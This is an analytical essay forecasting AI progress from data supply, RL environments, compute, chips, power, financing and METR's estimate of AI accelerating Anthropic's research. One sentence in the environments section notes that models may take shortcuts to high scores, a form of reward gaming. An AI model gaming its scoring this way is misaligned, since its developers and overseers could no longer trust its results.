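In the Chinchilla formula, enlarging a model reduces only the loss that comes from having too few parameters, so a developer must also add training text to get the most from a compute budget. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter (D = 20N), C = 6ND becomes C = 120N², so ten times the compute requires about 3.2 (√10) times as much text.

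| | A run of Grok 4's size | Ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁷ |
| Parameters | 2.0 trillion | 6.5 trillion |
| Training tokens | 41 trillion | 129 trillion |

The table counts all the compute as pre-training, so it overstates the need for text if a large share goes to reinforcement learning. But developers often train smaller models for longer because they are cheaper to run, and with the same compute, a model half the size is trained on twice as much text.

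If training compute grows fivefold a year, it increases tenfold in about 17 months. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so on that trend a training run using ten times as much compute would be expected about now.

### When public text runs out

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) compared that demand with the supply of text. In a 2024 revision, they estimated that the indexed web holds 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They based this on about 250 billion pages in Google's index, 7,000 bytes of text per page and roughly four bytes per token, and allowed for the uncertainty in each number. Common Crawl, the free archive behind most open training sets, holds about 130 trillion tokens, almost exactly what the larger run in the table would need.

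Much of that text is low quality. Villalobos and colleagues judged that developers could train on 10% to 40% of it without much loss of performance, and could reuse that part several times. After both adjustments, the effective stock was around 400 trillion tokens. The largest training sets in 2024 had about 10 trillion tokens and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, the 40-fold increase needed to reach 400 trillion takes log 40 / log 2.4 ≈ 4.2 years, which gives their median date of 2028, with a full range of 2026 to 2032.

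A training run that used the whole stock of data efficiently would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times as much as Grok 4. If compute keeps growing fivefold a year, training runs would reach that size in mid-2028, so the projection still fits the compute trend.

Finding more text would not delay the date by much. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the whole web, including pages that search engines can't reach, contains 3,100 trillion tokens. That is six times the indexed web, but demand that grows 2.4-fold a year would use up the extra text in about two years.

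An earlier forecast of a data shortage has already failed. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate by Villalobos's group that high-quality English text would run out by 2024. Training runs kept growing after that date, partly because careful filtering turned ordinary web pages into training data as good as books and encyclopaedias.

### Reading the same text again

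Muennighoff and colleagues tested how repeating training text affects a model's performance. They trained more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, for between one and 1,500 passes through the data. One model with 8.7 billion parameters was trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of an identical model trained for one pass over 178 billion unique tokens.

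They fitted a formula for how much fresh text the repeated text is worth:

D′ = U × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−R/15))]

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and D′ is the amount of fresh text that would have been as useful. The 15 comes from the paper's experiments.

| Passes through the text | Worth this much fresh text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 × U |
| 4 | 3.7 × U |
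| 16 | 10.5 × U |
| Unlimited | 16 × U |

By this formula, the larger run above could train on 35 trillion tokens four times and lose very little. Sixteen passes still bring a useful gain, but returns fall quickly after that. The formula also overestimates the value of extreme repetition, because some models trained on the same data 44 times got worse partway through training. Adding computer code to the training data could help about as much as doubling the supply of text, even on tests with no code in them.

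The 2028 date already accounts for repeating text, so repetition can delay it further only if models learn to get more from each pass, which they might. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) found that diffusion language models, which learn by filling in hidden words instead of always predicting the next one, gain more from repeated text than standard models do. Leading developers would have to switch to this type of model to benefit. Research on standard models also continues, with *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) covering repetition in general and *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) covering text from particular fields, which is usually scarcer.

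### What happens after the text runs out

Running out would be less abrupt than it sounds. Suppose a developer has trained an efficient model on the entire effective stock of 400 trillion tokens, and afterwards can only make the model larger. The corrected Chinchilla constants from Besiroglu and colleagues give the following results:

| Further increase in compute | Fall in reducible loss if text keeps growing | Fall if text is fixed |
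|---|---|---|
| First tenfold | 34% | 30% |
| Second tenfold | 34% | 19% |
| Third tenfold | 34% | 11% |

The first tenfold increase in compute would lose almost nothing to the shortage, and at fivefold growth a year that increase would take until late 2029. After that, the shortage would slow progress considerably. The exact percentages are not very reliable, because the calculation takes a formula fitted to models of up to 16 billion parameters and applies it to models a thousand times larger. The prediction that the slowdown would begin gradually is more reliable, because it follows from having two separate penalties of similar size.

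If "compute alone" is read strictly, so that the kind of data stays fixed, pre-training can therefore keep growing until roughly 2030 before a shortage of text seriously limits it. The predictor reading can hold for longer, but only if developers find substitutes for text about as fast as they use it up.

### Text written by models

One substitute is to relax the filters and use more of the web. Poor pages seem to do less harm when a developer has plenty of compute. But Villalobos and colleagues counted 10–40% of the web, so keeping every page would expand the supply by a factor of only 2.5 to 10, enough for one to three years of growth.

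Models can also write their own training text, for example by restating a textbook in ten different ways or working through thousands of new algebra problems. The supply has no obvious limit, but generating the text takes compute, so using it to make up for a shortage of human writing increases demand for chips. A model with N parameters uses about 2N FLOP to write a token, and training a model of the same size on that token takes about 6N. If only one draft in ten is good enough to keep, each usable token takes about 20N FLOP to write, over three times as much as training on it.

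Text that a model writes from memory contains no facts about the world that the model didn't already have, and no amount of compute changes this. The text may present those facts in a form that is easier to learn, which can be very useful, but it will also repeat the model's errors. New information comes in when something outside the model checks the drafts, such as a program that runs the code or a person who knows the subject.

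The same is true of training on another model's output. A smaller company can use it to reproduce much of a leading model's knowledge, but the company with the best model has no better model's output to train on.

### Which professional work a computer can check

Reinforcement learning avoids the shortage of text by having models learn from their own attempts at tasks. Environments then become the scarce input. Each environment consists of a task, the software needed to do it (for example, a copy of an accounting system with a fictional company's books) and a way to score the result. Specialists usually have to write the task, and only some kinds of work can be scored automatically.

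| Work | What a computer can check | What it can't check, or not soon |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | Whether the program runs and passes its tests | Whether colleagues can maintain it, or the client wanted it |
| Bookkeeping | Whether accounts balance and match bank records | Whether an unusual treatment will survive an audit |
| Data analysis | Whether the result is right for simulated data | Whether the question was worth asking |
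| Law | Whether cited cases exist and required clauses are present | Whether the argument persuades a judge |
| Investment research | Whether a forecast came true, months later | Whether the analyst was right or lucky |
| Management consulting | The arithmetic | Whether the advice helped the client |

Most occupations include work from both columns, so what reinforcement learning can reach varies by task within each occupation. An accountant's routine work is about as easy to score as a programmer's. But the right-hand column contains much of what clients pay senior people for, and AI developers have to score that work with human graders or with another model that follows an expert's marking guide. Each is either slower than a test or more likely to reward a confident summary with plenty of caveats.

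Developers don't publish what they spend on environments. The best public indication is the roughly $1 billion a year that Scale AI and Surge AI each earned from selling training data of all kinds. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites press reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025 and that Anthropic spent just over 40% as much. By comparison, spending on specialists looks small enough that developers could afford to increase it several times over.

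Money can buy many environments. To use made-up but plausible numbers, if a specialist costs $200 an hour and needs 20 hours to build and test an environment, $1 billion pays for 250,000 of them. Good environments are harder to buy because the builder has to anticipate every shortcut a model might take to a high score. So the supply of environments is unlikely to stop progress in any one field by a particular date. It is more likely to make progress uneven, with AI improving at professions roughly in the order that someone pays for and can score their work.

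### How much skill reinforcement learning buys

Pre-training gives a model feedback on every token it predicts. A model that works through a programming task may write 100,000 tokens and get back one result, pass or fail. In information theory, a result with probability p of success carries

H(p) = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂ (1 − p)

bits of information. At p = 50% that is one bit, the most a pass-or-fail score can give. At 1% it is 0.08 bits, because the model nearly always fails and learns little from failing again. At 99% it is also 0.08.

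Models learn most from tasks they complete about half the time, so environments become less useful for training as models improve, and developers must keep commissioning harder ones. Longer tasks also use more compute per attempt but return at most one bit of information, unless developers add scores for partial progress. This helps explain the poor returns on reinforcement-learning compute that Ord estimated.

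One bit of feedback can still be valuable because it shows whether the work succeeded, while most of the feedback in pre-training concerns word choice. The length of software tasks that AI can complete has grown rapidly, which suggests that developers have so far overcome the inefficiency of learning from so little feedback where answers are easy to check.

Hardware improvements are also helping reinforcement learning, which consists largely of inference because models must produce long attempts. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing power. Forecasters who count only FLOP would miss the faster growth in inference capacity.

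### How fast compute is growing

Several growth rates circulate, and they measure different things.

| Quantity | Growth a year |
|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models, since 2020 | 5× |
| OpenAI's total compute, 2023–2025 | about 4× |
| The world's total AI compute, 2025 | about 3× |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× |
| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× |

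All five figures come from Epoch AI. The training figure is the least certain for recent models, because the largest known run is still Grok 4, from 17 months ago, and Epoch AI has had little data on closed models since early 2025. *Slowdown After 2028* separately compares the chips behind GPT-4 with those planned for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, in 2026. Raw computing power rises about 160-fold in four years, or 3.55-fold a year. The Abilene site could train a model with about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, close to what the fivefold trend implies for today.

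Training runs can grow faster than a company's total compute only by taking a larger share of it, and a company's compute can grow faster than the world's only in the same way. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20%, and the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half. The rest was used for services such as Instagram's recommendations, smaller companies' models, and much other work that nobody has itemised.

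That leaves room for a few years of faster growth. If two companies start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs each year while the world's total triples, they have about 80% after five years. If the total grows only 2.5-fold a year, as chip sales now do, they reach that share in three years, at the end of 2028. After that, their compute can grow little faster than the whole industry's. This limit matters most on the root-cause reading, which depends on a developer's total compute.

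### The length of a training run

Part of the growth in training compute came from longer training runs. Epoch AI finds that training time for leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months make little sense.

Training runs have a best length because chips and methods improve while a developer waits. If a company wants the best possible model on a fixed date, starting later leaves less time for training but allows better chips and software. If these improve at a combined exponential rate g, a run of length t delivers effective compute in proportion to t × e^(−gt), which is greatest when t = 1/g. With software improving threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40, so the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, which is Epoch AI's central estimate. If runs keep lengthening on Epoch AI's trend, they will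 reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

The limit may be closer than that. If software improves tenfold a year, which was Anson Ho's best guess, and hardware improves 1.49-fold, the best length for a training run is only four and a half months.

Once runs stop getting longer, fivefold growth falls to 5 / 1.4, or about 3.6-fold, unless developers make up the difference with more chips. This is nearly the same as the growth of computing power in *Slowdown After 2028*. So the limit on run length slows growth, probably in 2027, but can't stop it.

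### Power and places to put the chips

In August 2024, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, looked at the supply of power, chips and data and at the delays in moving data between chips. They concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 400 times as much as Grok 4. Getting there by the beginning of 2030 takes growth of about 3.8-fold a year, so their limits would slow the fivefold trend somewhat without breaking it. (Such a run would want about 800 trillion tokens, twice the effective stock of text.)

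AI computing now draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to New York State's power use, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. OpenAI's data centres alone grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, and the company expects to pass 10 in 2027.

Electricity is a small part of a data centre's cost. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that a one-gigawatt data centre takes about $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. A developer could therefore pay much more for power with little effect on its total costs. The constraint is the shortage of sites that already have a large grid connection, permits and equipment on order. Anthropic has spread one of its projects over five sites with different developers so that it doesn't have to wait for any one of them.

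A gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, so most of the sites that can open before the end of 2028 are already planned or under way. *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a round-up of Epoch AI's research, forecasts that no site will be much larger than SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis until the second half of 2027. Larger sites should then bring the size of the largest site back to its old trend. Meta's Hyperion, one of these, should have the computing power of 3.7 million H100 chips by January 2028, about two and a half times as much as Colossus 2 has now. Power and construction therefore seem likely to delay the largest training runs by perhaps a year, and developers can shorten the delay by training across several sites.

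### Chips and the price of using them

The supply of chips is tighter. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, announced in January that it would spend up to $56 billion in 2026 on more capacity. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports that customers were still asking for more. In 2025 memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor, limited output, while the processors themselves did not. Memory now accounts for 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024.

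Growth in chip sales seems to have kept slowing since 2024, but Epoch AI doesn't find this further slowdown statistically significant, and it may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Demand for AI computing is growing much faster than supply. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that token use is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce tokens is growing 3.4-fold. The demand figure comes from rough proxies, such as the number of tokens Google processes. But by May the price of an hour on an AI chip had already risen about 30% that year, which is unusual for computer hardware.

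A shortage of computing capacity for running AI affects professional work most. Epoch AI estimated how many tokens the world's Blackwell chips, a recent Nvidia generation, could generate each second at the end of 2025 with a large open model. The estimate was 20 billion for short requests, but only 500 million, a fortieth as many, for requests with 128,000 tokens of background material, as when an agent works in a large body of code. Estimated demand, between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second, is well below the first figure but could easily exceed the second.

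The chip shortage raises the price of compute now and slows its growth as long as factories expand more slowly than demand. It could also delay the day when companies prefer AI to their own staff, even if models pass every test on schedule. Better efficiency has the opposite effect, and users with simpler needs can move to smaller models.

### Who pays

According to Epoch AI, most of the growth in training compute since 2010 has come from higher spending, with better hardware playing a smaller part. Training costs have recently risen 3.5-fold a year, and that can't go on for long. If total spending on AI infrastructure is $1 trillion in 2027, and chip performance per dollar improves 1.49-fold a year, spending would have to rise about 2.7-fold a year (4 / 1.49) to keep compute growing fourfold a year. It would reach $7 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030, about a sixth of the world's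 current output. Epoch AI concludes that such growth would be feasible only if AI had by then begun to speed up the economy dramatically.

Analysts expect nothing of the kind. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows spending by the largest cloud companies at $777 billion in 2026 and then roughly level from 2027. If spending on chips follows the same path, if performance per dollar keeps improving at 1.49-fold a year and if nobody retires old chips, capacity grows like this:

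| Year | Expected spending | New capacity compared with the year before | Total capacity compared with the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $1.1 trillion | 2.1× | 2.3× |
| 2028 | $1.2 trillion | 1.6× | 1.9× |
| 2029 | $1.1 trillion | 1.4× | 1.7× |
| 2030 | $1.2 trillion | 1.6× | 1.6× |

If the last three rows are right, compute would still grow about fivefold between the end of 2027 and the end of 2030, compared with 27-fold at the recent rate of threefold a year. If the length of tasks AI can finish grows with compute, the slowdown would add years to the time AI needs to reach a given task length.

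The analysts may well be wrong again. The Next Web (2026) reports that their consensus forecast for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July. The analysts seem to follow the companies' announcements, which rarely cover much beyond the next year.

Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle are already spending more than they take in. Epoch AI calculated in June that their capital spending was growing 70% a year and their cash from operations 23%, so spending would overtake cash around the third quarter. *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that this had happened by the end of October. *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (Axios, 2026) reports that the five companies had raised $255 billion from investors by June, more than twice as much as in all of 2025.

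They have also promised far more than they have spent. 凤凰网's *3万亿美元AI豪赌* (2026), a Chinese article on figures that Bloomberg compiled, puts their commitments at about $1.3 trillion in future leases and $1.9 trillion in other purchases. Alphabet's share is over $1 trillion, nearly eight times what it was a year earlier. Some of the money is for things other than data centres, and some of Meta's leases run for 30 years. The total therefore doesn't show how much they will spend on data centres in the next few years, but the commitments do make a sudden halt expensive.

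AI developers have less cash than the cloud companies, but so far they have been able to borrow. In Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), Campbell Hutcheson traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced when its revenue was under $9 billion a year. About $34.5 billion pays for Google's TPU chips. A separate company borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, using the lease payments to repay the lenders. Broadcom, which profits from each chip, has promised to cover most of the loss on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on most of the $30 billion, but wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without Broadcom's promise. Another $15.2 billion pays for data centres, with similar support from Google.

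Hutcheson concluded in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit. The example supports his conclusion, but this method of financing depends on a few suppliers with good credit, and their commitments accumulate. Broadcom and its partners want to extend the method to more than 20 gigawatts by 2028, which would cost about $760 billion at $38 billion a gigawatt.

AP's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) describes a sell-off on 5 November of shares in companies tied to data centre construction. On 25 November, Nvidia's shares fell 8.7% and the Nasdaq 100 index was briefly 20% below its record close, according to Reuters' *Nasdaq sinks about 4%* (2026). New tariffs and the prospect of higher interest rates contributed to the fall, but investors also doubted that the spending on AI would pay off. In October, they had sent Meta's shares down 7% after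 results that looked strong, except that the company had raised the low end of its forecast for this year's capital spending and its free cash flow was negative (Phillips, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*, 2026).

Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its target. The company had planned to spend about $50 billion on compute this year. Its revenue had tripled in the year to August. The November figure is the most worrying one for lenders, because deals like Anthropic's work only if lenders expect that sort of growth. Two flat months may mean little, especially after a model that customers didn't much like, but a flat year would reduce how much OpenAI could borrow.

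Companies can keep using the chips they already have when share prices fall. Meta still has over $82 billion in cash and securities, and most data centres under construction will open regardless. Lower share prices will affect the weaker companies first. Oracle, whose shares fell to their lowest in more than three years, doesn't expect positive free cash flow until 2028 and is counting on suppliers and customers to pay some of its costs up front. With ten-year US government bonds yielding about 5%, new loans to AI companies will probably cost more than Anthropic's did.

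Money is the limit most likely to slow the growth of compute, and it is already raising the price. Because sites take about two years to build, a loss of confidence in 2027 would reduce the supply of compute mainly in 2028 and 2029. By about then, the leading developers will have little of other users' share of compute left to take over. Even if spending then stayed flat, better chips would keep adding capacity. Growth would stop completely only if lenders and shareholders gave up on AI altogether.

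## Whether AI's help with its own development breaks the link to compute

A shortage of money or chips would slow the growth of compute, but AI progress might not slow with it if AI does part of the research. AI that writes code and runs experiments adds research labour much faster than hiring does. Capability can then rise faster than training compute, and a forecast that only extends the compute trend will give dates that are too late. Nearly all the evidence that this has begun comes from one company.

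### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided free use of its models. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

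METR did not test Anthropic's unreleased models, but it saw their benchmark scores. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR also knew when each model had become available to most employees. These dates matter because a model can help with research long before its public release, or without ever being released. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that the public models alone could be read as showing one jump, at Mythos, with no other change of pace. The unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend.

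Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Their main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5–2.8×) |
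| Other reasonable ways to do the analysis | 1.1–2.9× |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2×, though 1.3× or 3× would not surprise it |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes from the index, which has no natural unit. Ten points near the top may or may not represent as much progress as ten points lower down, depending on how difficulty is assumed to be spread across tasks. Brinsa reports that most of the assumptions METR tried fit the data about equally well. At the low end, 1.1×, there is hardly any speed-up to explain. Anthropic also had a fairly slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later pace look more impressive than it was.

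METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. It thought factors other than AI had probably contributed a lot in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the increase, perhaps 80%. It called this judgement substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure. AI was mostly helping people with research. It could not yet, by itself, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although Bot Mutiny reports that researchers described "signs of life".

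Outsiders can't check the 80%. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR states that the redactions removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic redacted it because it could speed up competitors. METR also saw estimates of algorithmic progress that it could not describe, and these would show most directly whether software had advanced faster than compute.

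Anthropic's estimates were close to METR's. In August it had said publicly that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of two, but its private central estimate was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models from mid-July had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This gives METR's figure some support, but not independent support, because Anthropic supplied the data for both.

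### Research compute may have grown too

METR ruled out training compute, which leaves open the possibility that Anthropic spent more compute on experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it had every reason to. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour includes work by people and by AI. The split of the credit then follows in a few steps:

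1. AI multiplies the company's research labour by K.
2. In the formula, the gain from one more unit of research compute is proportional to (labour / research compute)^0.55. More labour therefore makes each experiment more valuable, because there are more good ideas waiting for a test.
3. If the price of compute and the value of progress stay the same, the company adds research compute until this gain falls back to its old level. That happens when research compute has also grown K-fold.
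4. Software progress then speeds up by K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K. On a logarithmic scale, labour supplies 55% of the increase and compute 45%.

If we apply this split to METR's 80%, about 44 percentage points come from AI and 36 from research compute. The other 20 still come from whatever else changed.

The interviews fit this account. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI's help they now try far more. Running more experiments takes more compute, unless the experiments have become much smaller.

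The weakest assumption is that the price of research compute stays constant. Anthropic has to buy extra research compute in a tight market or take it from training runs and paying customers, and each additional chip probably costs more than the last. If the cost of an extra unit doubled every time research compute doubled, research compute would grow only as K^0.35, and AI's part of the 80 points would rise from 44 to 62. The true figure could easily be between 44 and 62.

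Public data on compute spending don't show whether research compute has risen above its earlier trend in the past year, as Tadepalli's argument requires. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for the whole of 2023. But a long-run growth rate of fourfold a year doesn't show a recent rise above trend, and the spending includes the cost of serving customers. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has proposed reporting how it allocates compute, and regular figures of that kind would be the best test. Anthropic dropped a planned check by METR of the split between capabilities and safety.

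Tadepalli and METR could both be right, because they may be answering different questions. If Anthropic bought extra research compute only because AI had made experiments so easy to set up, then without AI there would have been neither the extra labour nor the extra compute, and METR could reasonably credit AI with both. Separating the two matters for predicting what would happen without the extra chips. If AI triples research labour and research compute rises with it, the rate of software progress triples. If research compute stays on its old trend, the rate rises by a factor of only 3^0.55, or about 1.8. So Anthropic's acceleration fits the view that compute is the root cause better than it first appears to, but compute isn't the only cause, because AI labour speeds up research even without extra compute.

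Better AI models can also increase compute by earning more revenue, which pays for more chips. Todd describes this loop in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* When he wrote, Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold.

### How much faster the researchers must be

Ajeya Cotra draws a more dramatic conclusion from the same report. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she argues that doubling the overall pace takes far more than doubling researchers' speed. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

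Training compute supplies part of the overall pace and has not sped up, so software has to make up the difference. If compute and software each used to supply half of the growth, software must now progress three times as fast. Cotra allows for two to three times. She then treats labour and research compute as equally important, each with an exponent of 0.5, so the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in software, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to hold the new pace. She settles on about 10×, with a wide margin, meaning that every researcher works as if they had ten days for each day outside, which is worth much more than a team of ten.

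The answer depends heavily on whether research compute rose as well:

| Speed-up in software progress | Labour uplift needed, equal exponents | Labour uplift needed, exponents of 0.55 and 0.45 | The same, if research compute rises with labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 4× | 3.5× | 2× |
| 2.5× | 6.3× | 5.3× | 2.5× |
| 3× | 9× | 7.4× | 3× |

If Tadepalli is right that Anthropic scaled up its experiments, the last column applies, and an uplift of 2× or 3× would have been enough before ideas became harder to find. The third column agrees with a July note from METR (2026), where a researcher guessed that AI's overall speed-up would reach 2× when researchers' own uplift was around 3.5×.

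Squaring also magnifies any error in the starting figure. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of 1.3×. If compute and software contribute equally, that speed-up requires software progress at 1.6 times its old pace, and therefore a labour uplift of 2.6×. An overall speed-up of 3× would require an uplift of 25×.

Cotra notes that her 10× is close to the 12× that Anthropic's staff report. But the 12× comes from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji, and Brinsa says METR treated them as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier staff survey gave little evidence about risk, partly because it is hard to get calibrated answers to such questions. Greenblatt doubted even the much lower figure of 4×. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he thought it very unlikely that AI was helping Anthropic's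 staff as much as working four times as fast would. People can honestly report a large gain on the tasks they hand to AI while the rest of their work takes as long as before.

### A late start on reinforcement learning

The blogger Nostalgebraist, who had criticised Cotra's 2020 forecast, has a more mundane explanation for Anthropic's faster pace, which is that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. If so, Anthropic spent the past year making gains that OpenAI had already made, and its progress will slow once it catches up.

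Several of METR's findings fit this explanation. The speed-up shrinks from 1.9× to 1.4× when other developers' models are included, Anthropic was fairly slow before late 2025, and METR thinks causes other than AI mattered a good deal at first. The explanation could hold even if total training compute didn't grow faster, because compute for reinforcement learning can grow much faster than the total.

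However, this explains late 2025 better than October 2026. By then the first large gains should have been fading, and METR thought that AI's share of the cause had grown. METR also saw separate data on pre-training, reinforcement learning and the compute used for each, so it could have considered a late start, but readers have to trust that it did so convincingly.

The two explanations lead to different predictions. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's January results, predicted that growth in task length would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of compute spending. If Anthropic's pace slows even as its researchers use AI more, Nostalgebraist was probably right. If developers that started reinforcement learning earlier also speed up, a late start can't be the main cause.

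### No speed-up at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), by contrast, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research. AI had automated some parts of the work, but people remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reported that AI wrote most of DeepMind's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. It also reported that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, which DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

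DeepMind credited compute for a model that beat its trend, while an evaluator credited AI for Anthropic's faster trend. Both could be right, since Anthropic may have had better models for this kind of work, or used them more. The two companies also used different indices, and on some reasonable assumptions Anthropic's acceleration nearly disappears. DeepMind was assessing itself in a safety report, where finding no acceleration is the reassuring result. Still, its result is a reason not to measure AI's effect on research by how much code AI writes. Even if writing code takes almost no human effort, research may not speed up much if people still have to decide what to test and wait for the results.

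Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, soon gave a different impression. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). He may have been describing newer models, since DeepMind released several in those weeks. AI could also contribute a great deal without speeding up progress, because if ideas keep getting harder to find, a lab may need more and more help from AI just to maintain its pace. A remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a measured trend, but it makes October's finding a less reliable guide to 2027.

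### Whether the speed-up can feed itself

Progress would no longer depend on growth in compute if better AI did enough research to sustain it without more chips. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

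By Greenblatt's formula, if OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year and its research compute fourfold, its total research input grows 1.6^0.55 × 4^0.45, or about 2.4-fold. Suppose this growth has been just enough to keep software progress steady while ideas became harder to find. Now suppose that the number of chips stops growing, AI does all the research, and software that is s times as efficient supplies s times as much AI labour. Research input then grows by a factor of s^0.55. To keep progress steady, s^0.55 must be at least 2.4, so software must become at least about five times as efficient each year.

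| Software progress before the chips stopped | Growth in research input it would now produce | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3× a year | 1.8× | Progress slows |
| 5× a year | 2.4× | Progress keeps its pace |
| 10× a year | 3.5× | Progress speeds up |

The break-even point falls in the middle of the published estimates of software progress, which run from about 3× to 10× a year for leading models, so on this calculation nobody can yet say whether AI's research would sustain itself on a fixed supply of chips. Two factors make a slowdown more likely than the table suggests. Innovations that depend on scale would lose part of their value if training runs stopped growing, and a developer has to train a new model before most improvements take effect. But better software might make each AI researcher more skilled as well as reduce the compute needed to run it. Labour would then grow faster than efficiency,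 and progress could speed up even from 3× a year.

The supply of chips is still growing, so AI's labour can speed up progress for some time even if the speed-up would never sustain itself. But under the same formula, a developer whose research compute stalls gets less and less from each further increase in labour. Doubling labour alone multiplies the rate of progress by 2^0.55, an increase of 46%.

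### Turning uplift into a date

The AI Futures Project builds these feedbacks into a forecasting model. One of its milestones is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is close to the standard of a company preferring AI to its programmers, but the milestone assumes the company can keep only one of them, so people might still add something to the AI's work.

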